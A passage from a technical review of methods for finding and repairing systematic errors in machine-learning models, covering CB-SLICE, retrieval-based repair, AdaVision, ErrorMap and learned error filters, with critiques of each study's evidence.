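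This last detail can separate two causes that need different repairs. In one task, the researchers had a model add two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 for 3 plus 3. More varied examples of the digit 3 might help there. In another group, it recognised both digits as 1 but gave the wrong sum. The researchers had coloured 90% of the training pictures of this pair red, so the model had rarely seen the pair uncoloured. This fault is in the second stage, and adding more uncoloured pictures of the pair would be the obvious repair.

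A description can also show that an explanation is incomplete. The bird photographs come from an existing dataset made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, with most landbirds placed on land. The concept models still recognised about 80% of the landbirds on water. For one group of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, the CB-SLICE description included both the background and a wrong prediction of "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so the size error could plausibly have contributed to the misclassification.

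### How CB-SLICE compares with earlier methods

The researchers tested CB-SLICE on four image collections, each with two known weaknesses. The first number in each cell is precision-at-10. The second is homogeneity, the share of the best-matching group that belongs to the known slice. The results are for concept models whose two stages were trained one after the other:

| Data | Domino | George | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
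|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Sums of digits | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

CB-SLICE had the highest homogeneity on all four collections and the highest precision on three. George matched its precision on cats and dogs. Spotlight and plain k-means did much worse on both measures. The comparison didn't include InfEmbed, so we don't know whether it works better than CB-SLICE.

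CB-SLICE had a large advantage because it clusters only the errors, while most of its rivals have to sort all the images. The published accuracies for the bird photographs imply that the model made about 115 errors on 3,696 validation images. The two known slices contain only about 5% of the images but about 44% of the errors. Random groups would therefore have an average homogeneity of about 0.03 among all the images and 0.22 among the errors. Plain k-means scored 0.03 on this model, no better than chance. CB-SLICE's 0.70 is still far above 0.22, so the concepts clearly help, but a fair test would also give the other methods only the errors. The researchers suggest that working only with errors probably explains the advantage in precision.

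Grouping only errors also leaves the groups without an error rate. To get one, an engineer has to measure the model's accuracy on new photographs that fit a group's description, as in the zebra example.

The homogeneity score favours small groups, as *CB-SLICE* acknowledges. Suppose a known slice contains 100 images. A group of ten images, all from the slice, scores 1, although it contains only a tenth of the slice. A group of 120 images that includes 90 from the slice scores 0.75. Under SpotCheck's rules, the first group alone would not count as a discovery, because it contains less than 80% of the slice. *CB-SLICE* defends its choice by arguing that small groups can separate different failures within a broad slice. That may be true, but the score doesn't distinguish useful subgroups from arbitrary fragments.

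CB-SLICE also returned more groups than most of its rivals. On the celebrity faces it used 16, while Domino used two. Domino's number was based on a standard measure of how well clusters separate, although Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted 25 groups in their own experiments. The scoring keeps only the group that best matches each known slice, so a method with more groups has more chances to match. Comparing all the methods with the same number of groups, and reporting how much of each slice they found, would remove this advantage.

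### The need for a concept model

An engineer who wants to debug an ordinary network has to train a concept model as well, and the second model may have different weaknesses. On nearly every known weak group, the concept models did worse than the ordinary networks:

| Group | Ordinary network | Concept model, stages trained in turn | Concept model, stages trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75% | 48% | 64% |
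| Cats outdoors | 68% | 56% | 38% |
| Dogs indoors | 76% | 48% | 42% |
| Blond men | 96% | 77% | 70% |

The ordinary network recognised 96% of the blond men, so a weakness in the concept model on that group might hardly matter for the network the engineer intends to use. *CB-SLICE* presents its explanations as more faithful than Domino's because they come from the model's own predictions, but this applies only to the concept model. The groups may still show where the training data is poor, though the engineer has to check that her original network also fails on them.

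CB-SLICE also can't name a cause that isn't on its list of concepts. For the birds, the researchers added four backgrounds, including "lake" and "forest", to 112 existing concepts. For the sums of digits, they added "red". The method therefore had names for the planted causes before it started. With only bird parts on the list, it might still have grouped some of the affected birds, but it couldn't have named the background. Errudite's queries have much the same limit, because somebody has to think of the property first.

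A concept model allows an unusually direct test of an explanation. If a wrong prediction of "medium size" causes a group's errors, setting that concept to its correct value should also correct many of the labels. An engineer could count the corrected labels and compare that with the effect of correcting other mispredicted concepts. *CB-SLICE* supports its descriptions with selected examples and with figures on how often the concepts occur together in the data, but it doesn't report how many labels such corrections fix.

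## Data-Centric Debugging: retrieving examples similar to a failure

An engineer can take a few of a model's errors and retrieve similar inputs from other data, instead of clustering the errors. She can then test the model on these inputs or add them to its training data. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) added retrieved images to an image classifier's training data to repair the classifier.

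### From missed photographs to new training data

The classifier was a standard network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. To choose difficult classes, Singla and colleagues ran 20 accurate networks on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the same 1,000 classes. They kept the 160 classes with at least three photographs that all 20 networks got wrong. They then worked in six steps:

1. Take 1,031 photographs of these classes that the ResNet-50 misclassified in one part of ImageNet-V2. These are the seeds.
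2. Set aside another 719 misclassified photographs from the rest of ImageNet-V2 as held-out failures, and never use them in a search.
3. Search Flickr for the names of each class and download the results, about 953,000 images. The search term serves as the label, and nobody checks it by hand.
4. Remove any downloaded image that is too similar to a test photograph.
5. For each seed, retrieve the images with the same label that lie closest to it in an embedding. Use 46 per seed for training (47,426 in total) and four to check the new model on images like the seeds.
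6. Train a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet plus the retrieved images, and test it on the held-out failures.

Two similar seeds would often retrieve the same neighbours. The algorithm therefore repeatedly picks the closest remaining seed-image pair and removes that image from the pool, so every seed gets its full number of images.

The same-label restriction in step 5 matters because searching the whole pool often returned lookalikes from other classes. For a misclassified king snake, the search returned pictures without a king snake, which would have entered the training data under the wrong label.

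### Which embedding retrieved best

Singla and colleagues compared embeddings from four networks: the ResNet-50 they were trying to repair, a ResNet-50 trained to resist small image changes designed to mislead it, and two versions of DINO, a network that learns from images without labels.

Data-Centric Debugging first tested the embeddings on FOCUS, a dataset that labels both the object in each photograph and its setting, such as snow or night. For each photograph, it counted how many of the 25 nearest neighbours showed the same object and how many had the same setting. In all four embeddings, neighbours shared the object much more often than the setting. This is a problem for repair, because if a model fails on frogs in snow, more photographs of frogs on grass may not help. DINO ViT-S/8 had the most matches for both object and setting.

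The difference was much smaller after retraining. Images retrieved with DINO ViT-S/8 led to 29.62% accuracy on the held-out failures, compared with 28.09% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 26.98% for the other DINO network and 26.84% for the resistant ResNet-50. The lead over the ordinary ResNet-50 was only 11 photographs out of 719, and the other DINO network did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50, though Singla and colleagues conclude that DINO is significantly better for retrieval. In the *Domino* experiments, CLIP did much better than the classifier's own features. The choice of embedding may have mattered less here because the label restriction meant that the embedding didn't have to recognise the object.

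### How much of the repair came from retrieval

Several comparisons help separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of extra training data. The seeds-only row comes from the later, peer-reviewed version, in which Singla and colleagues added more baselines. The third column is calculated from their published accuracies on the full set of 1,668 photographs that the held-out failures came from. The original network classified 949 of the 1,668 correctly.

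| Images added to the training data | Held-out failures now right | Photographs once right, now wrong | ImageNet accuracy, same 160 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0% | 0 | 62.9% |
| Seeds only | 15.58% (112) | 119 | 63.8% |
| Random images from the pool, 47,426 | 20.17% (145) | 113 | 63.9% |
| The whole pool, 952,022 | 23.09% (166) | 217 | 49.2% |
| Retrieved with DINO ViT-S/8, 47,426 | 29.62% (213) | 97 | 64.6% |

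The original network scores 0% by definition, because the held-out set contains only photographs that it got wrong. Two networks rarely make exactly the same errors, so a newly trained network will get some of these photographs right and will also make errors on others that the original got right. The network trained with only the seeds corrected 112 failures and made 119 new errors, so it was no better overall despite "repairing" 15.58% of the held-out failures.

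Random images from the same classes are a fairer baseline. Retrieved images did better than random ones by 9.45 points on the held-out failures and by about 5 points on all 1,668 photographs (63.85% compared with 58.81%). Retrieval therefore helped, but it accounts for much less than the full rise from 0% to 29.62%.

Adding the whole pool lowered ImageNet accuracy on the 160 classes by nearly 14 points, which Singla and colleagues attribute to the pool's many wrong labels. Adding the retrieved images hardly changed accuracy across all 1,000 ImageNet classes (76.47% before and 76.54% after).

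Most of the hardest failures remained. In a separate experiment, all 20 networks had misclassified both the seeds and the 264 held-out photographs. Training on images retrieved with DINO ViT-S/8 corrected 22 of the 264, compared with 21 for the whole pool and eight for random images. Some of these photographs may be mislabeled, although Singla and colleagues show several that are not.

### AdaVision: a person steers the search

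Data-Centric Debugging needs a collection of failures to start with. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, which needs only a written description of a suspected weakness, such as "stop sign in snow". AdaVision embeds the phrase with CLIP and retrieves the nearest images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images. The model under test processes these images, and the user marks some results as passed, failed or off-topic.

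For the next search, AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images, favoring failures in which the model was confident. It weights each failure by 1 plus the model's confidence and each success by 1 minus the confidence, so at 90% confidence it is 19 times as likely to pick a given failure as a given success. It mixes the embeddings of the chosen images and places the new query at a random point between this mixture and the original phrase. Queries near the phrase return varied stop signs, while those near the mixture return images that closely resemble earlier failures. A small classifier trained on the user's marks then moves likely failures to the top of the results.

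Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning tested strong models for 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision, and also did a round with a basic version that only searched by phrase. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision, and 28 of the 40 found at least one "bug" (a topic with eight or ten failures, depending on the task), compared with 16 in the basic round. Participants testing Google's commercial detector found that it missed stop signs partly covered by snow. This hypothesis is narrower than "stop signs in snow" and would require different photographs.

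Ten failures found by a search that favours failures can't be used to estimate an error rate. Gao and colleagues therefore retrieved new images using only each topic's words, left out those the users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that fit. On 30 topics about six ImageNet classes, the large classifier ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of these images. It failed on 1.3% of images retrieved with plain prompts such as "a photo of a banana", and on 7% to 9% of those retrieved with descriptions from two versions of Domino, after Gao and colleagues excluded the incoherent descriptions.

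The comparison doesn't isolate the value of steering by hand. Domino could search only ImageNet's validation photographs, whereas AdaVision's users searched the same web collection that later supplied the test images and had about 20 minutes per class to refine their topics. But the low failure rates for Domino's groups support Johnson and colleagues' finding that a coherent description often fails to identify a real weakness. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" described one of these groups well, yet the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

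### Repairing what the users found

Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 images, 20 from each topic. A comparison network received 600 images retrieved with plain prompts for the same classes:

| Further training | New images of the 30 topics, LAION-5B | The same topics, Google Images | Control topics | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 76.7% | 91.3% | 88.4% |
| 600 plain images | 82.5% | 82.9% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
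| 600 AdaVision images | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% | 88.4% |

Plain images account for more than half of the improvement on LAION-5B, so part of the apparent repair was the network adapting to web images. The remaining 8.7 points are a clear benefit of choosing the right images. The repair also worked on images from another source, Google Images.

The control topics test whether correcting an error makes the network worse at recognizing the class it had wrongly predicted. For example, the network often labelled lemons next to tea as consommé, a clear soup. It could have corrected this error by predicting "consommé" less often, so Gao and colleagues also tested it on pictures of consommé. Accuracy did not fall on 19 control topics of this kind.

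The experiment covered one round of repair on six classes. A detector would be harder to repair this way, because a mark of "failed" doesn't include the stop sign's location in the picture.

### Searching driving data

Retrieval is especially useful for developing self-driving cars because dangerous situations are rare in recorded driving. *From Failures to Fixes* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SERA, a retrieval method for simulated driving. A language model summarises logs of failures, such as "Agent ran a red light", as patterns, such as delayed braking near intersections. SERA then searches a bank of described scenarios for matches, uses the language model to identify what the selection lacks, revises it and trains the driving system on the result. Xia and colleagues report consistent improvements across several driving systems.

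SERA ranks each scenario by its average similarity to all the failure patterns, which can favour generic scenarios. With two patterns, for example, a scenario with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.5, while one with 0.6 and 0.6 averages 0.6. SERA ranks the second higher, even though the first is a much better example of one weakness. The revision step may correct this, but searching for each pattern separately would avoid the problem.

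An embedding of a whole picture can also miss the detail that makes a scene dangerous. *Semantic-Drive* reports that such embeddings often fail to distinguish a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the traffic lane, so an engineer searching for pedestrians in the lane may get mostly pedestrians on the pavement. *SearchAD* (2026) offers a benchmark for this kind of search, with 90 classes of rare objects. It leaves out images in which the relevant object covers fewer than 50 pixels, because some methods can only process low-resolution images. Its scores therefore don't measure how well a method would find very distant signs.

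Clustering can also supply the queries for retrieval. *MedQ-Engine* (2026) groups the failures of a model that judges the quality of medical images, then searches an unlabelled collection using the visual part of each group's centre, so every group can yield new data. But if a group merges two weaknesses, as often happened in SpotCheck, its centre may not closely resemble either.

### Using past errors without retraining

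In *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026), a model that handles images and text receives each new picture together with similar labelled pictures as examples. This is close to classic case-based reasoning, because each stored failure comes with its correct answer. On a collection of 200 bird species, accuracy was 82.15% when the examples could come from all the stored pictures, 80.34% when they came only from pictures the model had previously got wrong, and 46.12% when they came only from those it had got right.

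The collection of past errors may have helped more because it covered more species and was over four times as large, not because errors make better examples. The model had misclassified every stored picture of 77 species, so the collection of correct cases had no pictures of them. Those species made up 39% of the questions, and past errors scored 68.34 points higher on them. This accounts for about 27 of the 34 points between the two collections.

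### Near-duplicates and wrong labels

Suppose a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector misses one snowy stop sign for three seconds. The log now contains 30 failures, all involving the same sign. If an engineer divides them at random between training and testing, the retrained detector can score well by memorising that sign. To prevent this, she needs to keep all the pictures of one sign, or of one drive, on the same side of the split. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a similar rule that keeps an image, its near-duplicates and any tasks made from it in the same part of the data.

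For each class, Singla and colleagues set a limit equal to the smallest distance between any ImageNet training photograph of that class and any ImageNet test photograph. They removed a downloaded image if its distance to a test photograph was below the limit for its class. This removed only 929 images, about 0.1% of the pool. The rule is weak if a class has a training photograph nearly identical to a test photograph, because the limit is then close to zero.

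The same failure can also look different when the cars' positions change slightly. *Dynasto* (2026), which searches for failures in simulated driving, filters out highly similar scenarios using a distance limit calibrated on about 100 examples that people had sorted. It then groups the remaining failures by their sequence of events, because two failures in which a car cuts in at slightly different offsets may represent the same problem.

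Some apparent failures used as seeds are not model errors. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) examined 100 cases in which a model that answers questions about images disagreed with the stored label. Only 45 were model errors, while 37 labels were wrong and 18 cases were ambiguous. Retrieving more images like a mislabelled seed and giving them the same label would train the model to give wrong answers. A committee of AI judges rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels but also discarded a third of the real model errors.

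### Searching near what is already known

A search guided by earlier failures can return many versions of the same problem. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares two ways of searching for failures in a simulated test of a commercial self-driving truck. One method needed far fewer simulations, but the failures it found tended to follow a single pattern. The slower method found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur.

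Too many similar examples may also make a repair less effective. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), training a language model further on its failures helped most with 150 to 200 examples, and performance dropped slightly with larger sets. *ProbeLLM* suggests that redundant failures may have led the model to learn narrow patterns, but does not show that this caused the drop.

To widen the search, AdaVision prompts GPT-3, an older language model, for new topics, such as unexpected places to see a stop sign. Of the 34 participants who used these suggestions, 24 found them helpful. But the suggestions are based partly on topics that have already produced many failures, so an engineer should also test a random sample of ordinary photographs. This is an inefficient way to find rare failures, but it can reveal a weakness that resembles none of the seeds and that nobody thought to describe.

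## Exam and maths questions: do language models fail in patterns people can learn?

Most people who use a language model can't repair its weaknesses, but they can learn when not to rely on it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to teach this with automatically discovered groups of examples in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. When people used a detector to look for traffic lights in noisy images, the lessons raised the accuracy of person and detector together by 5.2%. The lessons had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of a language model. Showing people only a recommendation to use or ignore the model made their results worse.

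IntegrAI, the method behind the lessons, starts from records of how people answer on their own and when they choose to rely on the model. It searches an embedding for regions where people would do better if they changed when they rely on the model. Each region must contain a minimum share of the data, and the same choice (use the model or ignore it) must be best for most of the examples in it. A language model describes the region, then revises the description after seeing counterexamples from inside and outside it. This should help prevent descriptions as broad as "giraffes outdoors".

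Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why the exam lessons failed. The model's errors might not form patterns, or they might form patterns that IntegrAI missed. People might also have learned the patterns without getting more questions right.

### Do the patterns exist?

Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by labels that the datasets already contained. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school maths problems, each linked to one of 49 teaching standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. MMLU, the source of the exam questions, sorts them by subject. A group counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones:

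| Questions | Model | Groups worth teaching | Coverage of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 37.6% |
| MMLU, health | GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 36.7% |
| MMLU, maths | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 (all) | 100% |

The MathCAMPS results are good evidence of patterns. If the standards are about equally large, evenly spread errors would put about 2% of the errors in any one standard and about 10% in any five. The standards also existed before anyone looked at the errors, so they were not chosen to fit the errors.

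The result for MMLU maths is less informative. Every subject met the threshold, so the only pattern is that GPT-3.5-turbo was bad at maths. The threshold is the same for all models, so if a model gets more than a third of all questions wrong, even a group with an average error rate will meet it without being a systematic error.

Stringham and colleagues excluded one MathCAMPS standard with 0% accuracy so that it would not skew the analysis. Users would probably want to know about that standard most. But a score of exactly zero can also come from an error in the answer key or the marking, which would be worth checking for before teaching anyone to avoid such problems.

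The models in the study are all old, with GPT-3.5-turbo dating from 2023 and GPT-4o and the three Claude 3 models from 2024. The stronger GPT-4o had only one group above the threshold, so a current model may have none on school maths. Stringham and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold may be needed to find the rare weaknesses of accurate models.

### Can a program find them?

Since these groups were known, the researchers could test whether four methods would rediscover them. In direct prompting, they give GPT-4o all the questions a model got wrong and ask what they have in common. In D5, they also supply the questions the model got right and ask what distinguishes the two sets. IntegrAI and mapper graphs both start from embeddings. A mapper graph divides the embeddings into clusters, which can overlap, and links those that do. The program merges linked clusters as long as this raises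 the product of their error ratio and coverage, and GPT-4o then describes the result.

Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Each pattern received the rating of its best match, and the table shows the averages. The number of known patterns is in brackets:

| Model and questions | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
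|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

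Stringham and colleagues conclude that direct prompting nearly recovers the patterns, with scores close to 4. Its average here is about 3.6, and they warn that descriptions scoring 3 often omit key aspects and can mislead. For errors in abstract algebra, direct prompting's description mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups and scored 4. IntegrAI's description, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", scored 3, although it would hardly help anyone decide which maths questions to avoid.

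The researchers also write that prompting methods outperform embedding-based ones, but the table doesn't clearly support this. D5, a prompting method, did about as well as IntegrAI, and mapper graphs had the highest score in two of the six rows where they were tested. The particular method seems to matter more than whether it uses embeddings.

The two highest scores, both on MMLU maths, may be weak evidence of an ability to find failures. All five subjects counted as known patterns, so any good list of the topics in the questions would match them. Asking GPT-4o to summarise a random set of maths questions, including both correctly and incorrectly answered ones, would show how much of the 4.47 comes from recognising topics. The scores also don't penalise a method for proposing false patterns, and Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to compare the full sets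 of descriptions.

Adding the tested model's step-by-step reasoning to the questions gave mixed results. Where it lowered the score, the descriptions tended to mention complexity or the number of steps instead of a mathematical concept. Such descriptions score worse, but they might explain the failures better. If a model makes mistakes in long calculations, it will do badly on every standard that requires them, and "problems with many steps" will describe its weakness better than any one standard does.

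### Does teaching help?

Mozannar and colleagues judged their lessons by how many questions people got right with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues object that someone may know the model is unreliable on a topic but be unable to answer the questions herself. Suppose the model gets 40% of the four-option questions on a topic right. Someone who knows nothing about the topic would lower her expected score from 40% to 25% by ignoring the model and guessing.

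They therefore tested whether people could predict when the model would fail. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, read 20 MMLU questions and said for each whether they would use the model, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions from the earlier experiment, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again in a different order. Accuracy rose for 18 of the 20 participants, and the average rise was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). The average rise was 20 percentage points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 for the others.

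The effect varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Questions that fit no description | 0.00 | 0.63 |

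People improved only on subjects that the descriptions named, except for moral scenarios. One description said that the model usually succeeds on questions related to sociology, and participants seem to have applied this to moral questions too. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and only three times afterwards.

Stringham and colleagues similarly suggest that people applied a description to the statistics questions that doesn't clearly fit them. This seems unfair to the participants, because the description covered "questions related to math and involving quantitative calculations". MMLU also classes high-school statistics as maths, and GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate had exceeded the threshold on every maths subject. Participants who expected it to fail on statistics had learned the pattern they were taught, yet their accuracy fell.

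This can happen because an error-prone model may still be right most of the time. At an error ratio of 0.5, the model answers two questions in three correctly, so someone who always predicts failure on such a group will be right only a third of the time. Avoiding the model may still be sensible if mistakes have serious consequences, but the lesson will improve predictions only if the error ratio is above 1 or people can tell which questions in the group are difficult.

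The overall improvement is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The study had no control group, such as one that studied an unrelated lesson between the two rounds, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from thinking about the same questions twice. Participants received no feedback on the test questions, which makes memorisation unlikely, but the study doesn't show how they would do on new questions.

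Another problem is that the correct response to some questions was to recognise that no description applied, which nobody could do before seeing the descriptions. If these were five of the 20 questions in each round, the rise from 0 to 0.63 alone would add about 16 points to average accuracy. That is a large share of the reported gains, and it measures how well people remember the lesson rather than how well they understand the model.

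The study also makes it harder to attribute the original failure to IntegrAI's poor descriptions, because the lesson used those same descriptions and people apparently learned from it. We can conclude that people can apply a written rule when it names the topic, but we don't know whether this helps them get more questions right.

### ErrorMap: sorting answers by what went wrong

A subject label describes the question, but two models can fail the same question in different ways. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, therefore sort errors by what went wrong in the answer. ErrorMap works as follows:

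1. A language model reads the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and gives the first major error a short label.
3. It reads the labels in batches and builds a list of at most 25 categories, revising the list after each batch.
4. It assigns every error to one category, and can then divide each category in the same way.

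In one example, someone asked what the medicine Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described what the drug does, but the reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients. ErrorMap labelled the error "Omission of Required Ingredient List" and placed it under "missing required element".

Applying ErrorMap to about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets produced ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 categories. The table shows the six most common, along with factual errors. The last column covers MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Omni-MATH (competition maths):

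| Category | All datasets | Exam and maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misunderstood what the task required | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | under 1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of the errors on these exam and maths questions had little to do with reasoning, which the questions are supposed to test. Many of these errors were calculation or counting mistakes, or omissions.

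Still, the small number of categories doesn't prove that errors cluster. ErrorMap's instructions limited the list to 25 categories, so it would have returned a short list for almost any collection of errors. The percentages show only moderate concentration. The five largest of the 17 categories contain 54% of all the errors, compared with about 29% if every category were equally common.

The percentages also depend on which categories are available. In an earlier manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, people attributed 35% to missing knowledge. ErrorMap gave a similar distribution when it built new categories for that dataset alone. But with the fixed ErrorAtlas list, factual errors were only 3% of errors on the three exam and maths datasets. The two figures cover different models and partly different questions, but such a big gap suggests that many knowledge errors were put in other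 categories, such as "incorrect identification".

Most of the validation relied on another language model. It accepted about 91% of the diagnoses of individual errors, but it was shown each diagnosis before judging it and may have accepted some that were merely plausible. It also chose the assigned category over a random one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A random category is often easy to reject, so choosing between similar ones, such as "incomplete reasoning" and "logical reasoning error", would be a harder test.

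Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded ErrorMap's instructions for diagnosing errors and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand. 25 of them named a different error. They also rebuilt the list of categories with a larger sample and reworded instructions, and recovered 88% of the original categories. With a smaller sample and a different model, they recovered only 52%, though these included most of the common ones. ErrorMap therefore seems good enough for a rough overview of many errors, but an engineer shouldn't rely on its diagnosis of a single one.

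### Filters learned from a model's mistakes

Better evidence of clustering comes from rules that a program can check without relying on a language model's judgement. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) studies tasks in which software can check whether an output is valid, for example by trying to compile a program. Its system, PALLA, samples outputs from a model and groups the invalid ones by error message. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then writes short Python functions, called filters, to recognise each group. PALLA keeps a filter only if it catches invalid outputs and rejects almost no valid ones in the sample. It repeats the process twice, because blocking one error can expose others.

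One clear case was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, writing code in MLIR, a language that compilers use internally. PALLA learned 20 filters that together caught 74.2% of the model's invalid outputs. The three most active filters caught 51.7%. One simple filter, which looks for three operations that don't exist in MLIR, caught 35.0%.

Errors were much more concentrated for some models and tasks than for others. For the four other models on MLIR, the top three filters caught between 22.0% and 40.0% of invalid outputs. Across all the tasks, the figure ranged from zero, for Gemma 3 12B writing TypeScript (a programming language), to 75.5%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B summarising conversations without revealing private data. Gemma's programs already compiled 95% of the time, leaving only 25 failures to learn from, and all its filters together caught 4% of them. The five models in the study date from 2024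 and early 2025, so stronger models may often leave few failures to learn from too.

Models also differ in the errors they make, so what people learn about one model's weaknesses may be wrong for another. On MLIR, filters caught an average of 69.4% of invalid outputs from the model they were derived from, but only 24.4% of those from other models. The gap was smaller for summaries (83.4% and 68.1%) because all the models tended to leak names in similar ways.

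The nearly equal TypeScript figures, 68.6% and 65.3%, overstate how well the filters transfer. One filter rejects any output that begins with blank space. This worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B because its outputs that began this way were nearly always empty. Gemma often puts a blank line before a correct program, so the filter rejected most of its outputs, both correct and incorrect.

Kim and colleagues then used the filters to stop a model as soon as it began to make a known mistake and make it try again. With the filters, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 29 of 50 TypeScript tasks within ten attempts, up from 16, so they did more than make its programs compile. After the first round, one syntax error fell from 260 of 500 outputs to 7, while another kind of error rose from 23 to 51. Syntax errors had probably hidden some of the later errors, because a program with a syntax error may fail before the compiler reaches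 its other mistakes.

### Why a category is not a cause

The blank-space filter accurately describes a pattern but doesn't explain it. Blank space happened to accompany one model's empty outputs, but it doesn't stop a program from compiling. Subject labels and ErrorMap's categories can mislead in the same way, because people choose them to organise errors, and errors with the same label may have different causes.

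In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between individual failures, the categories researchers give them, the underlying ways in which a model fails, and the fixes engineers can apply. They argue that errors cluster strongly in any particular use of a model, and cite ErrorAtlas and several other lists of errors as evidence. But they acknowledge that nobody has measured how closely such categories match the underlying ways in which models fail.

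In one of their examples, two types of error accounted for 86.35% of failures across 14 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. One of them, AssertionError, usually means that a program ran but failed a test. The error has the same name whether the model misread the task, chose the wrong method or forgot a special case, so a high percentage in this category doesn't show that the models kept making the same mistake.

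Errors in different categories can also have the same cause. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run Python code can correct errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates. In one study they cite, this raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors were mostly misunderstandings of the problem. The errors that disappear when the model can run code probably all came from unreliable calculation.

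The same test could clarify the MathCAMPS results. Suppose a model does badly on adding fractions. It may calculate badly, misunderstand the word problems, or write correct answers in a form that the marking program rejects. An engineer could test each explanation separately by giving the model a calculator, restating the problems as bare sums, or having a person re-mark the answers. If the calculator eliminates most of the errors, "the model does badly on fractions" is too narrow a description, and the engineer should expect similar errors wherever the model has to calculate.

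## ProbeAgent: checking whether an agent's error recurs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files and running commands, and reads the results before deciding what to do next. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with each action and its result. Suppose an agent has to add up a column of sales figures and save the total in a report, but it produces no report. The agent may have got stuck on the sum, found the total but stopped without saving it, or tried to save it and overlooked an error message. Each cause needs a different repair, but a program that checks for the report gives the same result for all three. ErrorAtlas could also put them all under "missing required element".

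The mistake can also come long before the visible failure. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to draw a line chart in a spreadsheet. At step 21 it treated "Points and Lines" as selected in a dialog box, although the screen showed "Points Only". It carried on, and the finished chart had no lines. The chart alone wouldn't show whether the agent had misread the screen, clicked in the wrong place or misunderstood the task.

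Huang, Ma and colleagues (*ProbeAgent*, 2026) try to separate the causes of an agent's failures by experiment. Their system proposes an explanation for a failure, builds new tasks in which the same mistake should occur if the explanation is right, and runs the agent on them. It then groups the failures by cause.

### Clustering logs from robots and agents

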